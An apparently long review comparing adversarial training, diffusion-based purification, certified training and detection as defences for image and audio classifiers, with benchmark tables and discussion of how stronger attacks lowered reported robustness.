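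In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the 2019 method still had the highest certified accuracy at radii below 0.5. The paper's own method did better at larger radii. It keeps the diffusion denoiser but trains the classifier behind it with an adversarial objective, because denoised pictures aren't quite like the clean ones the classifier learned from. This training added 2.7 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8 points at 1.0, giving the best results at both radii.

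A likely reason is that random noise rarely points in the worst direction. Training on noise teaches f to label typical noisy copies correctly, but an attack on the vote searches for the direction in which f's errors are closest to the input.

In that comparison, the best CIFAR-10 results at both small and large radii came from models trained on adversarial inputs. This supports using adversarial training in practice, but the 2025 gains are small enough that most of the certified accuracy probably comes from smoothing and denoising.

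### Training on a bound instead of an attack

Certified training takes another route to a guarantee. An attack such as PGD finds one bad change, so the loss it reaches may be lower than the true maximum. A defender can instead calculate a number that the loss can't exceed for any change within the budget, and train the network to reduce that number:

loss found by PGD ≤ largest possible loss ≤ calculated bound

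Some methods compute the bound by tracking intervals through the network. With a budget of 0.1, an input value of 0.5 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If a unit in the first layer computes 2a − 3b, its value is highest when a is largest and b is smallest, and lowest when a is smallest and b is largest. The calculation continues layer by layer to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

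The bounds are often wider than the true range. Suppose two units both copy the same input value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the interval calculation treats the two units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can accumulate over many layers. Other methods use optimisation theory to get tighter bounds, but they need more computation.

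This training never generates adversarial inputs, so it is another exception to the literal claim that robustness requires training on them. It is still closer to adversarial training than smoothing is, because it and adversarial training both try to reduce the largest loss within the perturbation budget. Adversarial training estimates that loss from below, while this training bounds it from above.

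Pessimistic bounds also restrict what the network can learn. Training with one such method, by Wong and colleagues, tends to set many of a network's weights to exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues compared this method with smoothing on CIFAR-10 pictures. Smoothing the same small type of network certified more pictures at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing a larger network certified more at every radius. However, certificates from smoothing have a small chance of being wrong, while Wong and colleagues' are certain.

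Bounds can be more useful for L-infinity budgets, where smoothing is weak. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr could cite in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network keeps 44% accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest attacks so far, and the best newer ones keep over 70%, but neither figure comes with a proof.

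### A perfect detector would give a perfect purifier

Tramèr's main result connects purification to the claim that some test can separate adversarial inputs from clean ones. Consider a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a picture x up to a distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

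1. Run the detector on the input x′, and if it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search within ε/2 of x′ for any input that it accepts.
3. Return the detector's label for the input found.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x′. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x. The detector accepts this input, so its label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

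Steps 2 and 3 are a form of purification. They replace a suspicious input with a nearby one that passes the test, then classify the replacement. PixelDefend tried to do the same with its probability score. If a test caught every successful attack up to ε, purification would work up to ε/2 given enough time to search, but for a neural network the search is generally intractable.

Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. If the detector accepted an attacked picture with the wrong label, everything within ε/2 of that picture would have the same wrong label. But the point halfway back to the clean picture is within ε/2 of both pictures, so the robust classifier must label it correctly. The detector loses some clean accuracy because it also rejects clean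 pictures on which the classifier isn't robust.

Tramèr uses the theorem to check claims about detectors. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector against L2 changes of up to 2.9. If so, the construction would give a classifier with 75% accuracy up to 1.45, where the best adversarially trained network had 30%. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any then known. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks. Certified systems followed the predicted pattern closely, with 37% certified accuracy for a detector at 8/255 and 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

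The theorem implies that if any of the 12 claims were true, a slow classifier with remarkable robustness would exist. This doesn't prove the claims false, so Tramèr has to argue separately that such a classifier is implausible. The argument is that better robustness seems to need more data, while the construction uses only more computation for each input, and nobody knew how to turn such computation into robustness. That seems a good reason to doubt the claims, but it depends on what researchers know how to do.

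The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so two steps of length ε/2 can't take you further than ε. The L2 and L-infinity norms meet this requirement, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not.

### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

Montasser and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that knows only how to learn from ordinary examples can produce a robust predictor. They prove that it can, with a method based on boosting, which combines many imperfect predictors:

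1. For each training picture, add every altered version within the budget, with the same label.
2. Train the ordinary learner on a sample from this enlarged collection.
3. Give more weight to the versions it got wrong, and train it again on a new sample.
4. After enough rounds, let the resulting predictors vote.

(The full algorithm runs one such loop inside another, which keeps the number of original training pictures it needs independent of the number of allowed changes.)

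This is still adversarial training, even though the learner itself is an ordinary one, because the enlarged collection contains every possible adversarial input and step 3 concentrates on those that fool the current predictor. A second algorithm in the paper doesn't need the full list of changes, but it relies on an attack, called a "mistake oracle", to supply changes that the current predictor gets wrong.

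The first method is impractical for photographs. With a budget of 8 levels, each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, so there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of a single picture. The number of times the learner has to run grows only with the square of the logarithm of that figure, but the square is still about 76 million. Montasser and colleagues also construct problems on which any method of this kind must have at least some dependence on the logarithm.

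The theorem also assumes that the defender knows which changes are possible, and that some predictor in the class under study makes no errors under attack. Nobody knows whether a practical network with no such errors exists for photographs.

Under the same kind of assumptions, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives a more general result. If a class of predictors can be learned in the ordinary sense from enough examples, it can also be learned robustly from enough examples. The result doesn't cover how much time this takes. Montasser and colleagues cite a problem that a computer can learn efficiently in the ordinary sense but, under plausible assumptions, not robustly. Its designers built it for the proof, so it isn't evidence that robust learning is inefficient for photographs.

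### Extra computation after the input arrives

A purifier processes an input after the attacker has chosen it, while an adversarially trained network is fixed beforehand. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study whether this difference can matter. They compare detection, which flags adversarial inputs, with mitigation, which Gluch describes in *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?* as using additional computation to reach a safer or more accurate result. Purification fits this description, although mitigation is broader.

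Gluch and Goldwasser prove that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification, so a task that allows one also allows the other. This agrees with Tramèr's result. The equivalence fails for generative tasks, in which many different outputs can be correct. In a July 2025 version of their paper, they construct two generative tasks for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Mitigation needs much less data than the original training in one task and much less time in the other.

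In an October 2026 revision, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that a defence that does more computation after receiving the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. The revision has a different emphasis, and its abstract no longer mentions the equivalence for classification, but that doesn't mean the earlier proof was wrong.

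Tramèr argues that computation for each input is unlikely to add much robustness, but the new result is a case in which it provably does. The result is for generative tasks, however, and it depends on several strong cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. It gives no reason to expect that cleaning a photograph before classifying it will beat a well-trained network.

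For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that when the attacker's and defender's computing power differ by a quadratic gap, every learnable task has either a defence or a transferable attack, one that fools every defender in a given class. An earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), shows that some tasks allow a defence even against attackers with unlimited computation. These are tasks whose predictors have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class of predictors can produce. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet this condition, but the proof doesn't provide a way to train a defence on 50,000 photographs.

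## When does each approach do better?

Which system a defender should use depends on the attacks they expect, the number of inputs, and whether anyone can retrain the model. A proof that a robust classifier can exist isn't enough to make this choice. Many published comparisons are also of limited help because they test the two approaches in different ways.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

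*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) lists DiffPure at 71.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and an adversarially trained network at 70.9%. These similar scores are weak evidence that the two approaches are about equal, because the 71.3% matches the score from DiffPure's original evaluation, which used a weak attack.

*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with this budget, DiffPure scores 81.4% under BPDA, 71.3% under the original adjoint attack, 51.1% under Lee and Kim's attack, and 45.8% under its own attack. Using 45.8% instead of 71.3%, DiffPure trails by 25 points rather than appearing to tie.

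Li and colleagues' attack computes the exact gradient of the whole purification process. It takes 200 PGD steps and averages the gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier at each step. Doubling the number of runs or steps changed the score by less than half a point, so more of either probably wouldn't lower it much further.

Running the same attack on every system isn't necessarily fair either. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) shows that the choice of attack can decide the ranking. Adversarially trained networks score higher under PGD with averaged gradients, and purifiers score higher under AutoAttack, so a table that uses only AutoAttack favours purifiers. A better comparison uses each system's lowest score across attacks. Li and colleagues come close by using AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks and PGD with averaged gradients on purifiers.

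RobustBench can't show which approach does better, because it excludes models that behave randomly, including purifiers such as DiffPure. Most scores for purifiers come from their designers or from people attacking them, in tests that use few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested their network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while Nie and colleagues and Li and colleagues each evaluated DiffPure on 512, so a difference of two or three percentage points between such results means little.

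The gap is much larger under familiar attacks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of size 8/255, the best adversarially trained networks keep 73% to 75% accuracy, compared with 42% to 46% for DiffPure under the strongest attacks on it. On ImageNet, at 4/255, Zhang and colleagues list a large adversarially trained network at 59.6%, while later attacks reduced DiffPure with a smaller classifier to below 30%. If the defender knows the kind and size of attack to expect, adversarial training is the better choice.

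### Attacks that training didn't include

Defenders often don't know which attack they will face. A purifier trained only on clean images hasn't been fitted to any particular attack, so its designers expect it to handle unfamiliar ones better than an adversarially trained model would. Nie and colleagues claimed that DiffPure improved robust accuracy against unseen attacks by up to 36 percentage points.

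Their comparison used three attacks on CIFAR-10. Two had limits of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 1.0 in the L2 norm. The other, StAdv, shifts parts of the picture slightly instead of adding to the colour values. They took the figures for the adversarially trained networks from earlier papers, mostly one by Laidlaw and colleagues (2021):

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
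| Training on L-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Training on L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Training on StAdv attacks | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure, original evaluation | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Training on one attack gave poor protection against some of the others. With an L2 length of 1.0, for example, an attacker can change 63 colour values by 32 levels each, four times the largest change used to train the L-infinity network. StAdv exceeds that limit even more easily, because moving an edge between black and white by a tenth of a pixel changes the values along it by about 25 levels.

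In perceptual training, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the attack by a measure of visual similarity instead of a pixel norm. The resulting network's lowest score was 30.2%, compared with less than 8% for each network trained on a single attack. But each of those networks did better than the perceptually trained one on the attack it was trained for.

The 36 points are the difference between DiffPure's 70.9% under the L2 attack and perceptual training's 34.9%. Under the other two attacks, Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a different method designed for unseen attacks, which scored 40.0% and 49.6%. Later scores for DiffPure reduce the lead:

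| Attack | Original lead | Later DiffPure score | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 30 points | 45.8% | about 6 points |
| L2, 1.0 | 36 points | 60.8% | about 26 points |
| StAdv | 5 points | – | unknown |

The L2 figure in *AMRM-Pure* (2026) probably comes from Li and colleagues' tests, so the two papers don't provide independent measurements. The later tests also didn't use exactly the same settings as the original ones. In particular, DiffPure added slightly less noise in the L-infinity test, and Li and colleagues found that more noise increases robustness. The remaining leads are therefore approximate.

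The StAdv result comes from the original evaluation, which overstated DiffPure's L-infinity accuracy by about 25 points because of the gradients it used. A much smaller error on StAdv would eliminate the five-point lead.

So part of the claim survives against the networks of 2021. But adversarial training has improved since then, and newer networks also cope better with attacks they weren't trained on. Zhang and colleagues list two networks from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, one trained on each norm. The last row gives DiffPure's results under later attacks, with the L2 figure from Du and colleagues:

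| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on L-infinity attacks | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| Training on L2 attacks | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% |
| DiffPure | 89–90% | 42–46% | 78% |

The network trained on L2 attacks beats DiffPure against L-infinity attacks, even though its training did not include them. DiffPure beats the network trained on L-infinity attacks by about 8 points under the L2 attack. But for a defender who expects either attack, the relevant score is each system's lower one, because the attacker will choose the attack that works best. That score is 69.7% for the L-infinity network and less than 50% for DiffPure.

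This comparison uses a smaller L2 budget than the earlier one and leaves out StAdv, so it doesn't show how the newer networks would do against StAdv or the larger L2 attacks. Purification may still have an advantage there.

Even so, not being trained on any attack doesn't make DiffPure equally robust to all of them. *AMRM-Pure* lists DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 44.3% under an L1 attack with a budget of 12. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so this budget lets an attacker change every colour value by about one level, or switch 12 of them from one end of the scale to the other. On CIFAR-100, DiffPure's accuracy is 13.5% under the L1 attack and 27.5% under an L2 attack with a budget of 1.0. DiffBreak's smooth changes reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0% on CIFAR-10.

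### An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier

Purification looks best against attacks on the bare classifier, under which DiffPure kept almost all its clean accuracy.

Much simpler changes can also stop these attacks. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, found that about 38% of AutoAttack images stopped fooling an ImageNet classifier after ordinary conversion to RGB. Attacks often use fractional colour values, which the conversion rounds to whole levels. Filtering out fine detail raised accuracy to about 56%. If rounding can stop more than a third of attacks, a purifier's success against an attacker who doesn't know about it is weak evidence that it is robust.

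Adversarial training also does well here. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on images made to fool a copy trained without adversarial examples. Purification's main advantage is therefore that the defender doesn't need to retrain the classifier.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tests three defences that work without retraining, including the input-cleaning method DiffPure, against attacks built on a different model from the one they target. The defences made the attacks less successful but could also lower accuracy on pictures that had not been attacked.

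Newer defences can still depend on the attacker not knowing about them. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes altering each input to push the model's internal representation away from where the attacker left it. The paper assumes that the attacker doesn't know about this step, but also describes an attack designed to defeat the defence.

### Paying once or paying for every input

Adversarial training costs several times as much as ordinary training, but the finished network classifies each input at the normal speed. A purifier adds work to every input. Zhang and colleagues measured the average time per CIFAR-10 picture on one RTX 4090 graphics card:

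| System | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 0.00036 |
| CLIPure, faster version | 0.00041 |
| CLIPure with a diffusion model | 0.01 |
| LM-EDM, another diffusion purifier | 0.25 |
| DiffPure | 2.22 |

CLIP is a general image classifier, and CLIPure is a purifier built for it. At these speeds, CLIP would take about six minutes to classify a million pictures, and DiffPure would take nearly 26 days.

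By a rough calculation, adversarial training takes less computation than cleaning once a system handles more than about 4.5 million pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took a little over 10²¹ operations to train. A card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about four months, in which time DiffPure could clean about that many pictures. The estimate leaves out failed training runs and the training of the generative models, but its order of magnitude is still informative. A busy photo service could receive 4.5 million pictures in a day, while a hospital scanner might never produce that many.

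DiffPure can also run much faster than the table shows. Li and colleagues replaced its random denoising steps with DDIM, a deterministic method that can skip many steps. This version had 93.5% clean and 41.2% robust accuracy with 100 steps, and 91.8% and 41.4% with one. Since denoising takes nearly all the computation, using one step instead of 100 should reduce the time almost a hundredfold. Robust accuracy is about 4 points lower than with DiffPure's usual random method. Keeping the random method but taking fewer steps works badly, and with five steps clean accuracy was only 68.8%.

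Dai and colleagues take a different approach, filtering the picture and then restoring its detail, and report an average speed-up of 44 times over existing diffusion defences. Purification therefore doesn't have to be slow, but even a method that took a hundredth of DiffPure's time would take about 60 times as long as CLIP.

Slow defences also take a long time to test. Li and colleagues' attack runs the purifier 4,000 times per picture. At 2.22 seconds per run, that would take about two and a half hours per picture, or over seven weeks for 512 pictures, not counting the time to compute gradients. Processing many runs together reduces the time, but the time needed still helps explain why researchers use small test sets and why weak evaluations of purifiers have lasted so long.

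### Accuracy on clean pictures

Clean accuracy is easier to compare than robust accuracy because it doesn't depend on an attack's strength. Nie and colleagues' clean scores therefore remain useful even though later attacks lowered their robust scores.

On ImageNet, purification preserved clean accuracy better when both approaches used the same type of network. The table shows the most robust adversarially trained network of each type in their comparison:

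| Network | Adversarial training | DiffPure with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 73.6% |

DiffPure still lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points, from the 76.5% that Zhang and colleagues list for an undefended WideResNet-50. They also list two larger adversarially trained networks with clean accuracies of 77.0% and 78.9%, so a defender who can use a larger network may avoid the losses in the table.

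On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has overtaken DiffPure in clean accuracy. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, DiffPure scored 89.0%, while the most robust adversarially trained network of the same design scored 87.5%. The best networks adversarially trained on generated images now exceed 93%, and such images may also help on ImageNet.

A purifier is easier to adjust after deployment than an adversarially trained network. Reducing DiffPure's noise from t* = 0.1 to 0.075 raised clean accuracy to 91.0%, and the defender can switch the purifier off when there is no reason to expect an attack. An adversarially trained network loses clean accuracy even when no one is attacking it.

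### Models that are too general to retrain

CLIP is a harder case for adversarial training. One part turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures, so it can handle new sets of classes without further training.

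Adversarially training existing CLIP models on ImageNet makes them less accurate on other datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that two such models, TeCoA and FARE, were 79.6% and 77.7% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.2% for the original CLIP. A purifier that left CLIP unchanged would be especially valuable here.

CLIPure cleans the embedding instead of the pixels. Its faster version compares the embedding with that of a phrase that names no object, "a photo of a." It then takes ten steps that increase the similarity between them:

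u ← u + η · g(u)

Here u is the direction of the picture's embedding, g(u) is the gradient of the similarity, and η is the step size. The idea is that an ordinary picture should resemble this general phrase, while an attack makes the picture's embedding unusual. CLIP then classifies the cleaned embedding as usual. The method needs no training and takes only 14% longer than CLIP alone.

CLIPure's reported robust accuracy was 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, in each case about 4 points below its clean accuracy. Averaged across 13 datasets, it was 46% higher than FARE's in relative terms at 2/255 and 108% higher at 4/255.

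CLIPure's results gave reason for doubt. CLIPure adds almost no computation, yet it appeared to exceed the ceiling of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues had estimated for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also give the same 91.1% for CIFAR-10 at both 4/255 and 8/255. Unless that is an error, doubling the attacker's budget made the attack no more effective, which is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

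Wesego and Rooshenas attacked CLIPure again, using gradients that passed correctly through its cleaning steps. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The version with a diffusion model, which had originally scored 88.0%, also fell to 0%.

The formula suggests why the attack matters so much. Each step contains a gradient, g(u), so an attacker needs the derivative of that gradient to work out how a change to u affects the result. In one dimension, the derivative of the whole step is 1 + η · g′(u), but an attack that treats g as fixed uses only 1. CLIPure's step size, η, is 30, so the omitted term can be much larger than 1.

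Wesego and Rooshenas designed a competing purifier, and this test covered only CIFAR-10, so an independent test on the other datasets would be useful. But the 13-dataset comparison used the same kind of evaluation, so it can't support the claim that purification beats adversarial training for CLIP until someone repeats it with correct gradients.

Adversarially trained models can do poorly against changes larger than those they trained on. TeCoA and FARE trained against changes of up to 4/255 and had 44.3% and 33.3% accuracy on ImageNet at that limit, but only 10.0% and 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They did better against an unlimited attack that alters a generative model's inputs instead of individual pixels. Each lost about 16 points from its clean accuracy, while the two versions of CLIPure lost about 25. CLIPure still scored higher, at 69% and 71%, because its clean accuracy was much higher.

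For CLIP, adversarial training offers some robustness within the perturbation budget used in training, but it considerably lowers clean accuracy on other datasets. CLIPure preserves clean accuracy but may offer no robustness to an attacker who knows how it works.

### A detector for fake speech

In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) tested purification on audio rather than images. They used detectors that tell genuine speech from synthetic speech and assumed that the defender couldn't retrain them. The attacker adds a faint disturbance to a fake recording to make it pass as genuine.

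Purifying a recording too much can remove the small traces of the speech generator that the detector uses to recognize a fake, which is an unusual problem for purification. When Kayhan and Yan purified every recording more strongly than the level that worked best, the detectors made more errors under attack, and usually on unaltered recordings as well.

Their defence therefore cleans each recording lightly and checks how much the detector's score changes. If the change is small, the detector classifies the original recording. Otherwise, it classifies a more strongly cleaned version.

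The table shows the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the detector wrongly accepts fakes as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speech. Lower is better. AASIST and RawGAT-ST are two of the detectors, and quantisation simply rounds the sound values:

| Defence | AASIST, unaware attacker | AASIST, informed attacker | RawGAT-ST, unaware attacker | RawGAT-ST, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
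| None | 61.9% | 64.2% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Quantisation | 4.1% | 16.7% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| DiffPure, adapted to audio | 9.2% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| Kayhan and Yan's defence | 4.3% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

Purification helped, but much of the benefit disappeared when the attacker knew about it. On AASIST, Kayhan and Yan's defence flagged 93% of attacked recordings when attackers were unaware of it, but only 33% when they knew about it and kept the score change just below the threshold. Simple quantisation did better against these informed attackers, although the test used only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings.

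The informed attack was also fairly weak. It used only 20 steps and eight runs per gradient, and it relied on BPDA, which had greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness on images. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack could do more damage. They didn't test an adversarially trained detector, so the study shows that purification can help a detector that can't be retrained, but not that it is better than retraining.

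The defence could also be too slow for some uses. On one graphics card, it took 8 to 15 seconds to process an unaltered recording and 31 to 52 seconds to process an attacked one. That might be fast enough for checking evidence in a fraud case, but not for screening live phone calls.

### The choice under each condition

| Condition | Better-supported choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
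| The attack matches the one used in training | Adversarial training | Strong: several groups have attacked both, and the gap is large |
| The attacker may use either L-infinity changes of 8/255 or L2 changes of 0.5 | Adversarial training | Moderate: the lead is large, but the scores come from different tests |
| Larger L2 changes that training didn't include | Purification | Weak: the trained networks date from 2021 |
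| Smooth changes, as in DiffBreak | Neither | Weak: DiffPure failed on a small test that included no adversarially trained network |
| The attacker doesn't know about the defence | Either; purification if nobody can retrain the model | Moderate: both work, but the attacker may learn about the defence |
| Millions of inputs, or a need for fast answers | Adversarial training | Strong for DiffPure, weaker for faster purifiers |
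| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training with generated pictures | Strong for DiffPure as the alternative |
| Clean accuracy on ImageNet with the same network | Purification | Moderate: DiffPure led on three types of network, but newer training methods may narrow the gap |
| Robustness of a general model such as CLIP | Adversarial training, if the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable | Weak: one group broke CLIPure, on one dataset |
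| A speech detector that nobody can retrain | Purification or quantisation, depending on the detector | Weak: one study with a limited informed attack |

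## Does combining the two help?

Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier has added little or nothing in independent tests. A defender can instead leave the classifier alone and train the purifier on adversarial inputs. This has raised the purifier's accuracy, although most of the evidence comes from the purifiers' designers.

### A purifier in front of a robust classifier

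Athalye and colleagues found no gain from putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network, even though removing part of the change first ought to help a network that already resists most changes of 8 levels. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine newer defences that run an iterative procedure on each input. Seven of them change the input, and two change values inside the model.

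Five of the nine used a classifier that was robust by itself, so its accuracy without the added step shows what the step contributes. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Added step | Reported | Found on re-testing | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| HD | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
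| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Contrastive purifier | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |

Four of the steps made the classifier less robust, and the fifth made no difference. Some of the losses are too small to mean much, since most of the tests used only 1,000 pictures. HD also left the robustness of two other classifiers almost unchanged, at 59.2% and 45.2%. The evidence that these steps don't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm. AID-purifier is the clearest case of harm, because it also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 18.2%.

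The anti-adversary step can make a classifier look more robust without making it more robust. It changes the picture to make the classifier more confident in the label it already prefers. This can't correct a wrong label, but it makes the classifier confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and leaves a gradient attack little gradient to follow. When Croce and colleagues used RayS, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the step. Attacks made on the classifier alone lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

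Some of the other overestimates arose because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original picture when it fails to fool a model. Several designers had run AutoAttack on the robust classifier alone and then fed the results to the full defence, so most of their "attacked" pictures were clean. SODEF's measured accuracy was 60.9% with this method, but 52.2% when the attack returned the pictures with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the classifier.

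A purifier can also do harm. HD may move each colour value by up to 8 levels. Like PixelDefend, it can therefore add to the attacker's change and leave a value 16 levels from the original, twice the change that adversarial training at this budget prepares a classifier for. HD can also push a correctly classified picture across a nearby decision boundary.

AID-purifier did help on SVHN, where it raised accuracy at 12/255 from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack. But the classifier was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues got more than 40% from standard adversarial training.

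The other four defences started from classifiers with little or no robustness. Three gained 4 to 6 points. The fourth, which adds noise and removes it with a model of the clean distribution, went from 0% to 33.7%, though its designers had reported 69.7%. Li and colleagues later measured 37.7% for the same method with a larger classifier. So a purifier can add some robustness to an undefended network. None of the five steps in the table used a diffusion model, and a stronger purifier might still help a robust classifier. Croce and colleagues consider the general idea promising.

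### A denoiser trained on fixed attacks

The second combination trains the purifier on attacks. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, began with a network trained to restore the original pixels. The network removed part of the adversarial change, but with an attack budget of 4 levels on ImageNet it raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 20.0%, because the classifier's later layers amplified what remained.

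They therefore replaced the pixel loss with one based on the classifier's output:

loss = ‖F(g(x′)) − F(x)‖₁

F(x) lists the raw scores that the fixed classifier gives the clean picture, and g is the denoiser. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between those scores and the ones the classifier gives the denoised picture. The training set had 210,000 adversarial pictures, made from 30,000 photographs with FGSM and short iterative attacks on three networks. Accuracy rose to 75.2% on attacks with a budget of 4 levels and 69.2% on attacks with a budget of 16, compared with 76.2% on clean pictures. A version of the method placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

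The denoised pictures differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked ones did. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser partly removes the attack and partly adds changes that help the classifier. It therefore does more than map pictures back to the clean distribution.

All of their test attacks targeted classifiers without the denoiser. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. With a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label every time. The attack didn't need BPDA or averaged gradients because the denoiser is differentiable and has no random component.

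Training a purifier on adversarial inputs is therefore not enough if those inputs never include attacks on the purifier. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) also report that preprocessing defenses in general can make a model less robust to white-box attacks. One likely cause is that the training attacks are fixed and made without regard to the preprocessor. Training on attacks against the full system helped but did not completely solve the problem by itself.

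### Training against attacks on the whole system

The direct remedy is to attack the purifier and classifier together at every training step and adjust only the purifier:

min over g of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f(g(x + δ)), y) ]

This is Mądry and colleagues' objective applied to the combined classifier f(g(x)), with the weights of f frozen. In effect, it adversarially trains the first part of a deeper network. Training f as well could lower the minimum of this loss but not raise it, because f could still be left unchanged. Freezing f is a practical choice, because training takes less time and the defender may want to keep a classifier that already works.

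Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, use this classification loss as one of two terms:

loss = G + 0.1 · L(f(g(t(x′))), y)

Here t adds random noise to the attacked picture x′ and blanks out about a quarter of its patches, and g is a GAN-based model that fills in the gaps. G is the model's original loss, which rewards realistic pictures close to the input. As the formula is written, that input is the attacked picture, so the purifier may reproduce some of the attack as long as the classifier still gives the right label.

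On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 72.9%. With a larger classifier, the system reached 76.4%, which would beat the best adversarially trained networks. But AutoAttack is a poor test of a purifier that uses randomness, as it was for DiffPure.

Lin and colleagues also ran PGD with averaged gradients, using a smaller classifier and an L2 budget of 1.0. Training on attacks raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.8% in that test. The gain is plausible, but the attack took only 20 steps, and they approximated the purifier's gradient with BPDA in these experiments. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the system's accuracy under a strong attack.

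Training the purifier on FGSM attacks is another weakness. A version that only blanks out patches, without adding noise, had 92.0% accuracy under FGSM but 36.7% under 20-step PGD. Classifiers trained on one-step attacks fail in a similar way. The version with noise lost much less accuracy, which suggests that much of the purifier's robustness comes from the noise.

Lin and colleagues also tried their purifier with an adversarially trained classifier, which raised robust accuracy further but lowered clean accuracy. This result is more encouraging for this combination than Croce and colleagues' result, but it needs to be tested with exact gradients.

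### Teaching a diffusion model to undo attacks

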